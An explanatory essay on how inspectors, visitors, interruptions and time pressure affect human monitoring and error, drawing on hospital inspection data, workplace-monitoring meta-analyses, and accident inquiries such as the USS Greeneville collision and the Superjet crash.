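Of the 244,787 patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the 1.46 million admitted in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The 95% confidence interval runs from one in 450 to one in 10,000, so the effect could be substantial or close to nothing. As a check, the researchers randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real fall in mortality was larger than 99.5% of the changes the shuffled dates produced. The fall was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 percentage points, though its confidence interval is also wide (0.03 to 0.74).

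Anupam Jena, one of the researchers and a practising physician, had thought the result might be the opposite. In Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), he calls an inspection "an enormous fire drill" and says the distraction could easily have made care worse.

It's unclear what the staff did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in how long patients stayed, in infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile*, in deaths after cardiac arrest or in two standard measures of patient safety. According to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers say further analysis is needed to find out which changes in behaviour lowered mortality. Jena suggests that staff concentrated harder and let fewer things interrupt them. If so, the inspectors reduced distraction overall, despite adding some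 themselves. But hospitals might also have put more senior doctors on the wards that week, which would save lives without making anyone more attentive.

Deaths within 30 days also depend on much more than monitoring. A nurse who notices falling blood pressure can help prevent one, but so can a surgeon or a pharmacist. The study is good evidence that outside inspectors don't have to disrupt a complicated workplace enough to harm the people who depend on it, but only indirect evidence that someone watching a display would catch more with an inspector nearby.

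Mortality went back up when the inspectors left. A hospital can treat one week as an emergency but not a whole year, so the benefit might fade if the inspectors stayed permanently.

### Electronic performance monitoring

Many employers watch their employees all year, using software that counts keystrokes, times calls or records screens. Researchers call this electronic performance monitoring, although here the employee is the one being observed, by the software and the managers who read its reports.

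*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from studies going back to 1986. Across the 32 samples that measured performance, with about 9,500 people, the correlation between electronic monitoring and performance was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03). It made no difference whether the studies measured the quality or quantity of work. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress, with a correlation of 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17), which accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between people. Monitored employees were also slightly less satisfied with their jobs and slightly more likely to report behaviour such as wasting time online.

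Ravid, White and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, also found more stress and no evidence of better performance, based on 94 samples and 23,461 people. The two reviews cover the same field and probably share many studies, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

The software's correlation with performance averages zero, but the true correlation in a given setting could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2, based on the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimate between studies. Some employers may get better work with the software and others worse.

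The setting mattered more for stress. Laboratory studies found no relationship between electronic monitoring and stress, while field studies found a correlation of 0.16. This would fit if being recorded causes stress over years but not over half an hour. However, nearly all the field studies compared existing workplaces or relied on surveys, so some of the stress may come from the kind of job employers choose to record. Many of them took place in call centres, where the work is stressful anyway.

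Feedback made a larger difference. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave employees feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. The correlation with performance was 0.05 with feedback and −0.02 without, and neither differs reliably from zero.

These averages are compatible with the experiments with supervisors and cameras. Siegel and colleagues excluded studies in which a person watched without electronic tools, and much of the work in their sample was typing, answering calls or similar tasks with a steady output. In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Another observer may do little for someone who already works at a steady pace and whose every call leaves a record. A monitor who sees nothing happen for an hour has far more opportunity to drift off, so an observer who might notice can help more.

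How employers use the records may matter as well. In the first of two field studies in *The Invisible Eye*, employees handled calls better when less time passed between assessments of their work. All of them were under observation, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it. It does suggest that employees respond more to a supervisor who regularly looks at the recordings than to the recordings themselves.

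## The USS Greeneville collision during a visitor cruise

On 9 February 2001 the US Navy submarine Greeneville was taking 16 civilians on a day trip off Hawaii when it surfaced beneath the Ehime Maru, a Japanese fishing vessel that trained high-school students for work at sea. The Ehime Maru sank within minutes. Nine of the 35 people aboard died: four students, two teachers and three crew members, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Civilian presence cited in Greeneville collision* (2005).

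The submarine's guests had little in common with the observers in monitoring experiments. The guests asked questions, stood in front of equipment and presumably couldn't tell how well the crew was tracking other ships. The chief of staff of the Pacific submarine force, who outranked the captain, was also aboard and could judge the crew's tracking.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the collision using the submarine's sonar records, radar data from shore and interviews with the crew. Its *Marine Accident Brief* (2005) gives the time of each estimate the crew made of the Ehime Maru's position, so we can tell which mistakes came before the guests gathered in the control room and which came after.

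### How the crew tracked other ships

The crew of a submerged submarine can't see out, so they track ships by listening with passive sonar. They call each vessel they hear a "contact". Passive sonar gives a contact's bearing (its direction in degrees clockwise from north) but not its distance.

The crew works out a ship's distance from how fast its bearing changes. A ship moving across the line of sight at 10 knots changes bearing by about 6° a minute at 3,000 yards, but by only about 1° a minute at 16,000 yards. If the bearing hardly changes, the ship may be far away or coming straight at the submarine.

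To tell these apart, the submarine holds a steady course, speed and depth for a few minutes, called a "leg", then turns and does another. Comparing bearings from at least two legs narrows down where the contact is and where it is going. This is called target motion analysis. The submarine also has to turn now and then because its own noise stops it from hearing anything in the area behind it, called the baffles.

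On the Greeneville, three men in the sonar room listened for contacts. In the control room next door, a fire control technician tried different courses, speeds and distances for each contact until the predicted bearings matched the real ones. The result, called a "solution", showed whether the contact was "closing" (coming towards the submarine) or "opening" (moving away). He also had to record the contacts on the contact evaluation plot, a large paper graph on the wall.

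The officer of the deck used this information to direct the submarine's movements. He had qualified the year before, and the submarine had then spent four months in the shipyard. A screen in the control room normally repeated the sonar display for him, but it was broken that day. He reported to the captain, Commander Scott Waddle.

### From lunch to the collision

The day's plan scheduled steep dives and climbs for 12:30 and an emergency surfacing for 13:00, and the submarine was due at a point outside Pearl Harbor at 14:00. But the officers' dining room was too small for all the guests, so they ate in two sittings, and the second ended at about 12:45. The captain then went to his cabin to sign souvenir photographs. Shortly before 13:00 the officer of the deck realised the submarine would be late. When the second-in-command reminded the captain of the time, he replied, "Well, I guess we are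 going to be late."

The sonar operators had first heard the Ehime Maru at 12:32, almost due north and about 20 nautical miles away. As his usual precaution, the technician began with closing solutions, which treated the ship as approaching. At about 12:58 he changed the solution to opening, although he had no analysis showing that the ship was moving away.

The guests gathered in the control room at about 13:10. The steep dives and climbs began at 13:15, followed at 13:25 by a series of fast turns that scrambled the sonar display. At 13:31 the captain told the officer of the deck to prepare for and reach periscope depth, 60 feet, within five minutes. The captain's standing orders allowed at least eight minutes for the preparations alone.

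| Time | On the submarine | Actual distance to the Ehime Maru |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13:35 | The submarine finishes a turn to check its baffles | 3,282 yards |
| 13:37:00 | It starts up towards periscope depth | 2,724 yards |
| 13:37:48 | The technician changes his estimate of the distance from 16,000 yards to 4,000 | 2,510 yards |
| 13:38:30 | The submarine reaches periscope depth | 2,315 yards |
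| 13:39:50 | The captain is about to order a dive | 2,236 yards |
| 13:43:15 | The submarine hits the Ehime Maru | 0 |

At periscope depth, the officer of the deck swept the periscope round three times and reported no close contacts. The captain then took over and searched briefly, mainly where he believed the known contacts were. The submarine stayed at that depth for only 66 seconds. The sea was choppy, the air was hazy and the Ehime Maru was white. In the Navy's *Court of Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Collision Between USS Greeneville*, Nathman, Sullivan and colleagues (2001) note that the navigator had struggled that morning to find a white trawler again through the periscope at 8,000 yards. He didn't tell the captain or the officer who relieved him.

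The captain ordered a dive and then an emergency surfacing, in which high-pressure air forces water out of the ballast tanks and the submarine shoots upwards. He put one guest at the helm, another at the levers that released the air and a third at the alarm, with crew members supervising them. As the submarine rose, its rudder cut through the bottom of the Ehime Maru.

### Blocked displays and questions in the sonar room

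When the demonstrations began, 33 people were in the control and sonar rooms. Six to eight guests stood around the fire control station, between the technician and his paper plot. The technician stopped updating the plot without telling anyone, although Navy rules required him to get permission first. He told investigators that he had worked on many visitor cruises and had never maintained the plot while civilians were in the control room.

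The guests' presence can't explain all the missing entries on the plot. Navy officials who examined it found essentially no contact entries from about 12:43 until the collision an hour later. Nathman and colleagues say that the crew failed to maintain the plot properly for the last 45 minutes, and even that shorter period began about ten minutes before the guests came in.

The NTSB concluded that the technician's failure to keep the plot made no difference, because neither the captain nor the officer of the deck tried to look at it. But guests were standing in front of it, which may be partly why they didn't. The NTSB says elsewhere that the plot might have shown the captain that the submarine hadn't manoeuvred enough to locate its contacts.

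Guests also stood in front of two of the screens that the officer of the deck normally used. He said he couldn't move freely there but got close enough to see the screens. Nobody asked the guests to move away from the plot or those screens. The captain did ask some guests to step aside when they blocked a monitor showing the periscope's view.

In the sonar room, the three crew members were trying to talk to each other and to five guests at once. One of the crew, a trainee who wasn't yet qualified to work there alone, began to turn away from his display to answer questions. An off-duty sonar technician who had come in to fetch his jacket told him to keep watching it. The main operator didn't seem distracted.

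Accounts differ on how and when the guests left the sonar room. According to the NTSB, the off-duty technician asked them to leave at about 13:24, just before the fast turns. According to Nathman and colleagues, he offered to answer their questions himself, and they left as the crew prepared for the earlier dives and climbs. In both accounts, the guests had left before the hurried preparations for periscope depth began.

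Conversation in the control room may have done more harm. At about 13:33, the sonar operators picked up a new contact while the captain was explaining to the guests why a submarine checks its baffles. The NTSB thinks he may not have realised that the sonar supervisor was announcing a new contact. He later said he thought the submarine was still tracking the same two ships, but it had lost one and gained another.

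### The shortened legs

Before going to periscope depth, the captain should have held each leg for at least three minutes. He held the first for about 90 seconds, and the submarine's speed and depth were both steady for less than 25 of those seconds. He held the second for less than two minutes.

NTSB engineers calculated that on two full legs, the bearing to the Ehime Maru would have moved by about 50° in total, at 7° a minute on the first leg and 4° a minute on the second. That would have shown the crew that the ship was close. On the course the submarine actually took, the bearing moved by about 10°. The hurry therefore deprived the crew of the evidence they needed, as well as hurting their concentration. Even a perfectly attentive technician would have had trouble getting a reliable distance from the two legs the submarine actually took.

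Full legs would have taken about three minutes longer. The submarine was going to be late anyway, and a late submarine only had to contact the port authorities for instructions.

The captain gave conflicting explanations for the hurry. He told investigators that he hadn't rushed to get the guests back on time, and that if he had felt rushed he wouldn't have stayed in his cabin signing photographs. He said that the five-minute limit was a goal for the officer of the deck, whom he considered slow, and that he doubted even his experienced officers could have met it. But in his 2003 autobiography he wrote that he rushed because the guests had a later appointment. Both reasons could have played a part, since a captain who liked to push a slow officer may have pushed harder when he was running late.

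The officer of the deck skipped the briefing where he would normally have reviewed the contacts with the sonar supervisor and the technician. He blamed the lack of time, but he also said he would never have considered skipping it without the captain, the second-in-command, other department heads and the chief of staff there. Their presence made him feel safer about leaving out a check. The senior officers on the Greeneville hadn't said they were checking anything, whereas the visiting officers who improved detection at Fort Bliss were there to check the trainees' work.

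### Why the technician did not report the ship

About six minutes before the collision, the technician's solution put the Ehime Maru 4,000 yards away and closing. The display showed that the solution fitted the bearings well. The technician had orders to report any contact at 4,000 yards or less, but he didn't report this one.

He said he failed to notice the distance because he was trying to get everything done before the submarine reached periscope depth. He was also concentrating on the new contact, which he believed was the closest. If his account is right, hurry also explains why he said nothing.

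By about 13:40, the technician had entered three solutions that put the ship 3,000 yards away, which is hard to do without noticing. According to the NTSB's analysis, he discounted this result. The captain had just announced that he had "a good feel" for the contacts, and then looked through the periscope and reported no ships nearby. The technician said he responded by changing his estimate to 9,000 yards. Recorded data suggest he made this change only after the collision, so his account of his own reasoning may not be reliable.

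The technician may have failed to notice the distance, which would be a problem of sensitivity, or noticed it and deferred to the captain, which would reflect a strict criterion for speaking up. More time would have helped him notice the distance, but might not have made him much more likely to contradict the captain.

The NTSB says that crew members gave the captain no feedback if they disagreed with him, "particularly in the presence of the visitors", and that the technician was reluctant to interrupt him while he was directing activities for the guests. It is plausible that the visitors discouraged the crew from speaking up, but the evidence is thin. Every crew member the Navy or the NTSB interviewed said he had never doubted the captain's assessment. If that is true, the crew had few objections to withhold because of the guests.

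While the guests were aboard, the off-duty sonar technician told the sonar supervisor, the fire control technician and the second-in-command that he thought a contact was closing. He later decided that the pattern worrying him came from the submarine's own speed. The guests' presence didn't stop him from telling these three, but he never took his concern to the captain, so rank may have inhibited him more than the guests did.

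### How much of the collision was due to the guests

Several of the problems were there before the guests came into the control room at 13:10:

- The technician had already marked the Ehime Maru as moving away.
- The submarine had gone almost straight south and then almost straight north, which told the crew little about where their contacts were.
- The sonar screen in the control room was broken, and nobody had made a plan to compensate for it. The captain expected his officers to visit the sonar room more often, but the officer of the deck never went back there after his initial checks. The captain later said that he probably wouldn't have made his mistakes if the screen had been working.
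- The crew was used to deferring to the captain. The admiral in charge of the Pacific submarines had noticed his hands-on style a year earlier and told him to give his crew room to grow.

The collision could still have been avoided after the early mistakes. The NTSB accepts that the crew could leave careful analysis until shortly before periscope depth, because a submarine at 600 feet has little need to know exactly where surface ships are. The wrong solution from 12:58 would have been harmless if the crew had corrected it and acted on the correction, and the technician did correct it while guests were still in the room. The decisive period was therefore the nine minutes from 13:31, when the captain gave the five-minute order, to 13:40, when he ordered the dive.

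During those nine minutes, the guests seem to have affected the captain more than the people at the displays. He explained manoeuvres to them and may have missed the new contact as a result. He later said he was also hurrying to get them back. Most experiments on observers test a different effect, that of watching the person monitoring the system, whereas the guests on the Greeneville were mostly watching the captain.

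The guests were a cause of the collision in the sense that the submarine wouldn't have gone to sea that day without them. Nathman and colleagues found that the visitor cruise was its only mission. Under Navy instructions, cruises should not take place solely for guests. These guests were supposed to join a training voyage, but the captain had asked to postpone it. The emergency surfacing was also largely for their benefit. The captain called it training, but he had told the navigator that he was going to cancel it, and the NTSB concluded from the way he involved the guests that he had added it for them.

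A single accident can't show whether visitors make people worse at monitoring. To find out, we would need to compare the same captain, crew and manoeuvres with and without guests. Pacific submarines took 1,354 guests on 51 cruises in 2000, but nobody has reported how well their crews tracked contacts on those trips compared with ordinary ones. The technician's habit of abandoning the plot suggests that standards also slipped on other visitor cruises, where no collision drew attention to it.

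The guests probably made the crew's work worse, mainly by adding to the captain's hurry and taking up his attention. The evidence that they directly stopped the crew from detecting the Ehime Maru is much weaker. The submarine might have hit the ship even without guests aboard if the captain had rushed the same steps.

### What the investigators concluded

Accounts of the guests' role disagree partly because they answer different questions. Marine Link's *Navy Investigator* (2001) quotes Rear Admiral Charles Griffiths, who led the Navy's preliminary investigation, as testifying that the three civilians at the controls "had zero impact on the collision". He was referring to the guests who sat at the helm and pulled the levers under the crew's direction, not to those who stood in front of the plot. Marine Link also relays newspaper reports that the Navy's preliminary report listed the presence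 of civilians as a factor in the crew's failure to follow procedures.

The NTSB agreed that the guests did not directly cause the accident. It gave the probable cause as the captain's decision to order the emergency surfacing, together with poor communication among the captain, the officer of the deck, the technician and the sonar supervisor. The poor communication led them to analyse the contacts inadequately and take shortcuts on the way to periscope depth. The NTSB named the failure of the crew, and particularly the captain, to manage the visitors as a contributing cause. It did not determine whether a well-managed visit would have been safe.

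In the Navy's court of inquiry, Nathman and colleagues wrote that the crew could have avoided the collision simply by following existing standards for surfacing. They supported continuing the visitor programme, but wanted the Navy to decide which manoeuvres were suitable for demonstrations and to issue clearer rules. A Navy memorandum published by the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2001) quotes the court's opinion that the existing guidance on taking civilians to sea was "internally inconsistent and conflicting", and gives this as the reason for rejecting the court's recommendation to admonish the officer who oversaw the programme.

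At a disciplinary hearing, the Navy found the captain guilty of dereliction of duty and negligently hazarding a vessel. He retired that October. The Navy also disciplined the technician for failing to report the Ehime Maru.

### The Navy's 2003 rules on visitors

At the time of the collision, the Navy's instructions on visitor cruises didn't say whether guests could enter the control or sonar rooms, how many could be there, or when they could talk to the crew. In August 2003 the Pacific submarine force issued new rules, which the NTSB describes in detail.

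The rules required one escort for every four to eight guests, and the escorts could have no other duties during the voyage. A cruise could carry at most 24 visitors, including escorts from outside the crew. The captain had to make sure guests didn't interfere with the submarine's safe operation, and he or someone acting for him had to check the itinerary for places where they might crowd together. Guests could no longer operate equipment unless the force commander had approved it in advance and a qualified crew member supervised them directly.

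Captains also had to submit a written schedule of the main events. The force commander would then review the planned manoeuvres, taking into account the water depth and how many ships were likely to be nearby.

Other measures were only recommendations. The force advised captains to plan two sets of surfacing and diving manoeuvres, so that guests could watch in smaller groups. It also advised sending guests to the dining area, where they could watch a film or the periscope view, while the crew prepared to go to periscope depth. This resembles the "sterile cockpit" rule in aviation, which bars non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

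These measures would have kept the guests away from the plot and the sonar operators, and left no guests watching the captain during the nine decisive minutes. They would do less to stop a captain from rushing or a crew from deferring to him. Sending the schedule to the force commander might reveal an overfull plan, but the Greeneville's plan was workable until lunch ran late. The captain's standing orders already called for three-minute legs and a report of any contact within 4,000 yards.

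## Interruptions, demonstrations and rules on who may be present

Visitors take up space, ask questions and often expect to see something impressive, whereas an observer only has to watch. The visiting officers at Fort Bliss, for example, hardly spoke except to point out a missed signal. A customer on a demonstration flight may ask about fuel consumption in the middle of a turn, and the pilot will probably answer because the flight is meant to win the customer over. A tour party can fill a small control room until the staff can't see their displays or hear each other. If the visitors are senior, a supervisor usually has to leave the work to show them round, and the staff may not want to look confused in front of them.

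Psychologists have studied interruptions in some detail. Most of the evidence on crowding, demonstrations and rank comes from accident inquiries.

### How a lost place becomes an error

According to distraction-conflict theory, other people do harm by competing with the task for attention. An interruption can also do harm after it ends, because the person has to find their place again. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) tested how short an interruption can be and still have this effect.

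In one experiment, 300 students worked through a repeating cycle of seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. Every screen showed a letter and a digit in varying styles, colours and positions, and each step required a choice about one feature. At U, students reported whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at R whether one was red or yellow. Any step could be done on any screen, so students had to remember which step came next. About every six steps, a box appeared and they had to type a few characters into it before carrying on.

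Students were interrupted to type four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average. Immediately afterwards, they went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. When the interruption was two characters long and took 2.8 seconds, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. There was about one extra error for every 25 of the longer interruptions and one for every 43 of the shorter ones.

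After an interruption, students were as likely as before to give the right answer if they went to the right step. They also hardly slowed down, so they probably didn't notice that they had lost their place.

Altmann and colleagues suggest that working on one step keeps the next one ready in memory. An interruption pushes the current step out of mind, and the next step starts to fade. The other steps are still fresh from recent use, so one of them may come to mind just as quickly instead. After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one. Repeating a step could be dangerous if it is an injection, though it wastes only a few seconds if it is a check. A skipped step may never be done, because the person carries on from the wrong place and the later steps feel normal.

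In earlier experiments by the same group and others, interruptions usually made people slower but not less accurate. Altmann and colleagues think this is because the displays in many of those experiments showed more information, which let people work out where they had been in the task. A checklist that the person monitoring ticks off should help in the same way. Altmann and colleagues also accept that an interruption can reduce errors when it breaks up a dull task, as the telephone call did in Mackworth's clock test.

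### Interrupted nurses

In *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2010) observed 98 nurses giving 4,271 doses of medicine on six wards at two teaching hospitals in Sydney. The researchers recorded each interruption and each departure from procedure, such as failing to check a patient's identity. They then compared their observations with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

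Interruptions occurred during 53% of the doses the nurses gave. Each interruption was associated with 12.1% more procedural failures and 12.7% more clinical errors. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses were no less likely to make clinical errors than less experienced ones.

The raw figures are less clear. Nurses made a clinical error in 25.3% of uninterrupted doses and in 38.9% of doses with three interruptions, but the rate across all interrupted doses was 24.7%, slightly lower than with no interruption. The increase in clinical errors is concentrated in the minority of doses with several interruptions, and those may have been unusual in other ways. A complicated dose takes longer, which leaves more time for interruptions and more chances to make a mistake. The study's results fit well with the experiment on students, but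 they aren't enough to show that interruptions caused the errors.

Interruptions may affect decisions less than procedures. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports that people interrupted while gathering information made choices that were no worse overall, apparently because they remembered enough of what they had already read. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* describes research at George Mason University in which interruptions lowered the quality of people's work as well as taking up their time. A reviewer who weighs evidence and writes up the result could experience either effect.

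### The Superjet demonstration flight

On 9 May 2012 the Russian manufacturer Sukhoi was demonstrating its Superjet airliner to potential customers in Indonesia when the plane flew into Mount Salak, south of Jakarta, killing all 45 people aboard. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, a representative of a potential customer was sitting in the spare cockpit seat.

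The captain had started to fly a full circle to lose height before landing. The autopilot turned the plane only as far as the compass heading he had selected, so he had to keep selecting new headings to complete the circle.

| Time before impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 3 min 12 s | The captain selects a heading of 174°, almost due south |
| 2 min 42 s | He shows the guest the terrain display and says there is no problem with terrain |
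| 2 min 38 s | The guest replies, "Ya, it's flat" |
| 2 min 26 s to 1 min 48 s | The guest and the pilots discuss fuel consumption |
| 1 min 33 s | The plane reaches 174° and stops turning |
| 1 min 28 s | The co-pilot says he will call the controller once the turn is complete |
| 42 s | The captain selects a new heading and the plane starts to turn right |
| 38 s | The first terrain warning sounds |
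| 28 s | The captain switches off the warning system |
| 14 s | The last chance to avoid the mountain passes, according to simulator tests |

Five seconds after the plane had stopped circling, the co-pilot evidently thought it still was. The committee concluded that conversation unrelated to the flight had distracted the crew, so that the captain didn't select the next heading and the plane left the circle without anyone intending it. Much like the students in the UNRAVEL experiment, the captain knew the procedure but missed a step.

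The timing leaves some doubt about how much the conversation mattered. The discussion of fuel ended 15 seconds before the plane stopped turning, so the pilots had time to select another heading. After that they talked about the flight itself, and took a long time to decide which way to fly back to the airport.

The demonstration of the terrain display may have done more harm. The plane was pointing north-east at the time, towards flat land and the sea, so the display and the guest were right about the ground ahead, but the plane was turning. The committee thought the guest's remark could have helped convince the captain that the whole area was flat, partly because the guest was Indonesian and knew the region. When the warning sounded two minutes later, the captain suggested that the database might be at fault.

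The committee listed the distraction and the guest's remarks among the contributing factors, which it defined as events that might have caused the accident. This is the strongest link between a guest and an error in the three inquiries discussed here. The committee also found many other problems. The crew's charts had little information about the mountains. The controller was handling 14 aircraft without an assistant and believed the Superjet was a military jet. He let it descend to 6,000 feet, where the minimum safe altitude was 6,900. Nobody had entered Mount Salak into the radar system that should have warned him.

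The committee recommended that Sukhoi and the Russian authorities review how they conduct demonstration flights. It didn't recommend keeping customers out of the cockpit.

### The executives on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and Transocean toured the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that Transocean owned. They stopped at the drill shack, the cabin from which the crew ran the drilling, while the crew was testing whether the well was sealed. In this test, workers release the pressure in the well and watch whether it comes back, which would mean something is leaking in. That night, a few hours after the visit, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers.

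The national commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) on the spill describes a drill shack so full of visitors and arriving night-shift workers that it was "standing room only". Daun Winslow, a Transocean executive on the tour, noticed that the crew was confused about something. He asked his two guides, the rig's manager and its senior drilling supervisor, to stay behind and help. The manager had the crew tighten a leaking seal, and the fluid level above the well stopped falling.

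This should have made the test easier to interpret, because the leak could no longer be a harmless explanation for the odd readings. But the pressure kept coming back, eventually reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. One of the crew attributed this to a "bladder effect", but every expert the commission's lawyers consulted said no such effect exists. The group accepted the test as a success at 7:55 p.m., more than two hours after the visit. The senior supervisor said he had left before the pressure reached 1,400.

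The US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) estimated that the executives spent about five minutes in the drill shack. The two guides stayed about 15 minutes longer. The crew kept discussing the readings long after the tour left, which the board took as a sign that they were concentrating on the test. But the board had no detailed account of what people said during the visit. It found no conclusive evidence that distraction helped cause the blowout, but couldn't rule it out.

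The visit may have delayed help to the crew, because the rig's two most senior drilling people were acting as guides during a critical test. But without the visit they might have been somewhere else, and a visitor sent them to help. The board put more weight on the crew's expectations. The night-shift BP supervisor had seen about 50 of these tests and couldn't remember one failing, so he and the crew were ready to accept an explanation that let the work continue.

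### The crowd at Three Mile Island

Most of the people who crowded the control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania during the accident of 28 March 1979 were managers, engineers and operators who came in to help.

A relief valve stuck open at about 4 a.m. and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply within the first five minutes, when only a few people were in the control room. The crowd built up later, so it can't have caused that mistake, but it may have made the recovery harder. During the morning, radiation also forced people there to wear masks, which made it difficult to talk to each other.

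Soon after 6 a.m., Brian Mehler, a shift supervisor who had just arrived, had the operators close a backup valve. This stopped a leak that the people already there had missed for more than two hours.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, blamed the operators' errors mainly on poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still restricted access to control rooms as a precaution against what a crowd could do in an emergency, although it could not attribute any decisive error in the accident to crowding.

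### Visits that nobody investigates

These three cases, like the Greeneville collision, can show how a visit might lead to an error, but not how often it does. Investigators study flights that crash, and they don't usually listen to recordings of cockpit guests asking questions on flights that land safely. Sukhoi's crew had flown another demonstration earlier that day, reached the same point south of Jakarta and landed without trouble.

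Accident reports alone can't show whether visits are dangerous. We would also need to count the uneventful visits, which nobody seems to have done for cockpits, drilling rigs or control rooms. If guests were present on 5% of an airline's flights and on 5% of the flights that had accidents, the accident file would contain several alarming stories about guests, even though guests made no difference to the risk.

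Investigators may also give too much weight to a visitor's presence because they already know that something went wrong. For example, a five-minute conversation in a drill shack seems much more important after an explosion.

### The sterile cockpit rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced the sterile cockpit rule in 1981, after a series of accidents in which pilots had been chatting. In 1974, for example, an Eastern Air Lines crew talked about politics and used cars while approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, and hit the ground short of the runway.

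The rule bans non-essential activity during taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruising. It specifically mentions eating, non-essential conversation and non-essential calls between the cabin and the cockpit. The rule itself doesn't bar guests, so one could stay in the cockpit as long as there was no non-essential conversation.

Under a rule like this, the Superjet's crew would have had to put off discussing fuel consumption, since they were at about 6,000 feet and preparing to land. They would probably have had to put off showing the guest the terrain display too.

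There is no good estimate of how many accidents the rule has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1981, but airlines have also improved their training, aircraft and warning systems. Crews don't always follow the rule. In 2006 the pilots of Comair flight 5191 chatted while taxiing at Lexington, Kentucky, then tried to take off from the wrong runway, and 49 people died. US investigators listed the conversation as a contributing cause. The accident supports the reasoning behind the rule, but it also shows that it is hard to enforce when the pilots are alone in the cockpit.

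Hospitals have tested a similar idea more directly. In a randomised trial published by Westbrook and other researchers in 2017, nurses on some wards wore vests with a printed request not to interrupt them while they gave out medicines. Interruptions unrelated to the medicines fell from 50 to 34 per 100 doses on those wards. Nurses found the vests hot and cumbersome, and fewer than half wanted to make them permanent. The trial is good evidence that such rules can reduce interruptions, but it didn't show that patients received fewer wrong doses.

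A rule of silence could also stop people from passing on useful information. A flight attendant who notices an odd smell during the climb has to decide whether it is important enough to report to the pilots, and may wait until the plane is above 10,000 feet.

### Nuclear control rooms

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required each nuclear plant to give the person in charge of the control room clear authority to limit who could come in. Plants also had to set up a separate technical support centre, where engineers and managers could follow the reactor's instruments and advise the operators from outside the control room. The centre deals with crowding better than a ban would, because the operators still get help.

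The NRC also requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. In its guidance, it tells plants to keep out distractions such as games and reading unrelated to the job.

The effect of these rules is as hard to measure as that of the sterile cockpit rule. The NRC changed training, staffing and control-room design in the same years, so nobody can say how much the limits on access contributed.

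Keeping outsiders away doesn't make operators attentive. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after it learned that operators had been sleeping and playing video games on shift. Few visitors disturbed them, and they might have been more attentive if someone had been watching.

### Visitors who notice problems

Winslow saw the confusion in the drill shack within about five minutes, and Mehler, who came to the problem fresh at Three Mile Island, stopped the leak. Both knew the work well enough to recognise that something was wrong and had the standing to get others to act. A customer or a member of the public could probably do neither. Hospital death rates are lower during inspection weeks, which also suggests that outsiders with authority can do good.

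For this reason, regulators treat inspectors differently from other visitors. US airlines must let FAA inspectors into the cockpit but keep most other people out. NRC inspectors can enter a nuclear plant without warning, and the plant's staff must not tell their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

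## How time pressure changes detection and judgement

Visitors can also do harm by making people hurry. On the Greeneville, the captain's hurry left his crew to judge from two short legs of sonar bearings instead of two full ones. People who decide faster, with less evidence than they would like, usually make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off.

### The drift-diffusion model

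Suppose a baggage screener is examining a shape that could be a knife. Each moment adds a little evidence, some of it misleading. The drift-diffusion model represents the screener's running total of evidence as a point that starts midway between two bounds, one for "knife" and one for "no knife". On average the total moves towards the correct bound at a rate v, but random noise of size s pushes it back and forth. The screener answers as soon as the total reaches either bound, and makes an error if noise has carried the total to the wrong one.

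If each bound is a distance a from the starting point, then:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here the tanh curve rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Some papers, including *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*, use *a* for the whole distance between the bounds, which is twice the *a* used here.

A screener in a hurry can move the bounds closer together and so decide on less evidence. The table shows the effect when v and s are both 1.

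| Distance to each bound (a) | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 |
| 1.0 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |

Moving the bounds from 1.5 to 1.0 saves 0.60 units of time and lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points. Moving them from 1.0 to 0.5 saves slightly less time and lowers accuracy by 15 points. A little hurry therefore causes a fairly small loss of accuracy, but the loss grows faster as hurry increases.

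Deadlines also leave less time for deciding than they seem to. As *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* explains, a response time includes the time needed to take in the image and press the button. If those steps take 0.3 seconds, shortening a response from one second to half a second cuts the time for deciding from 0.7 seconds to 0.2.

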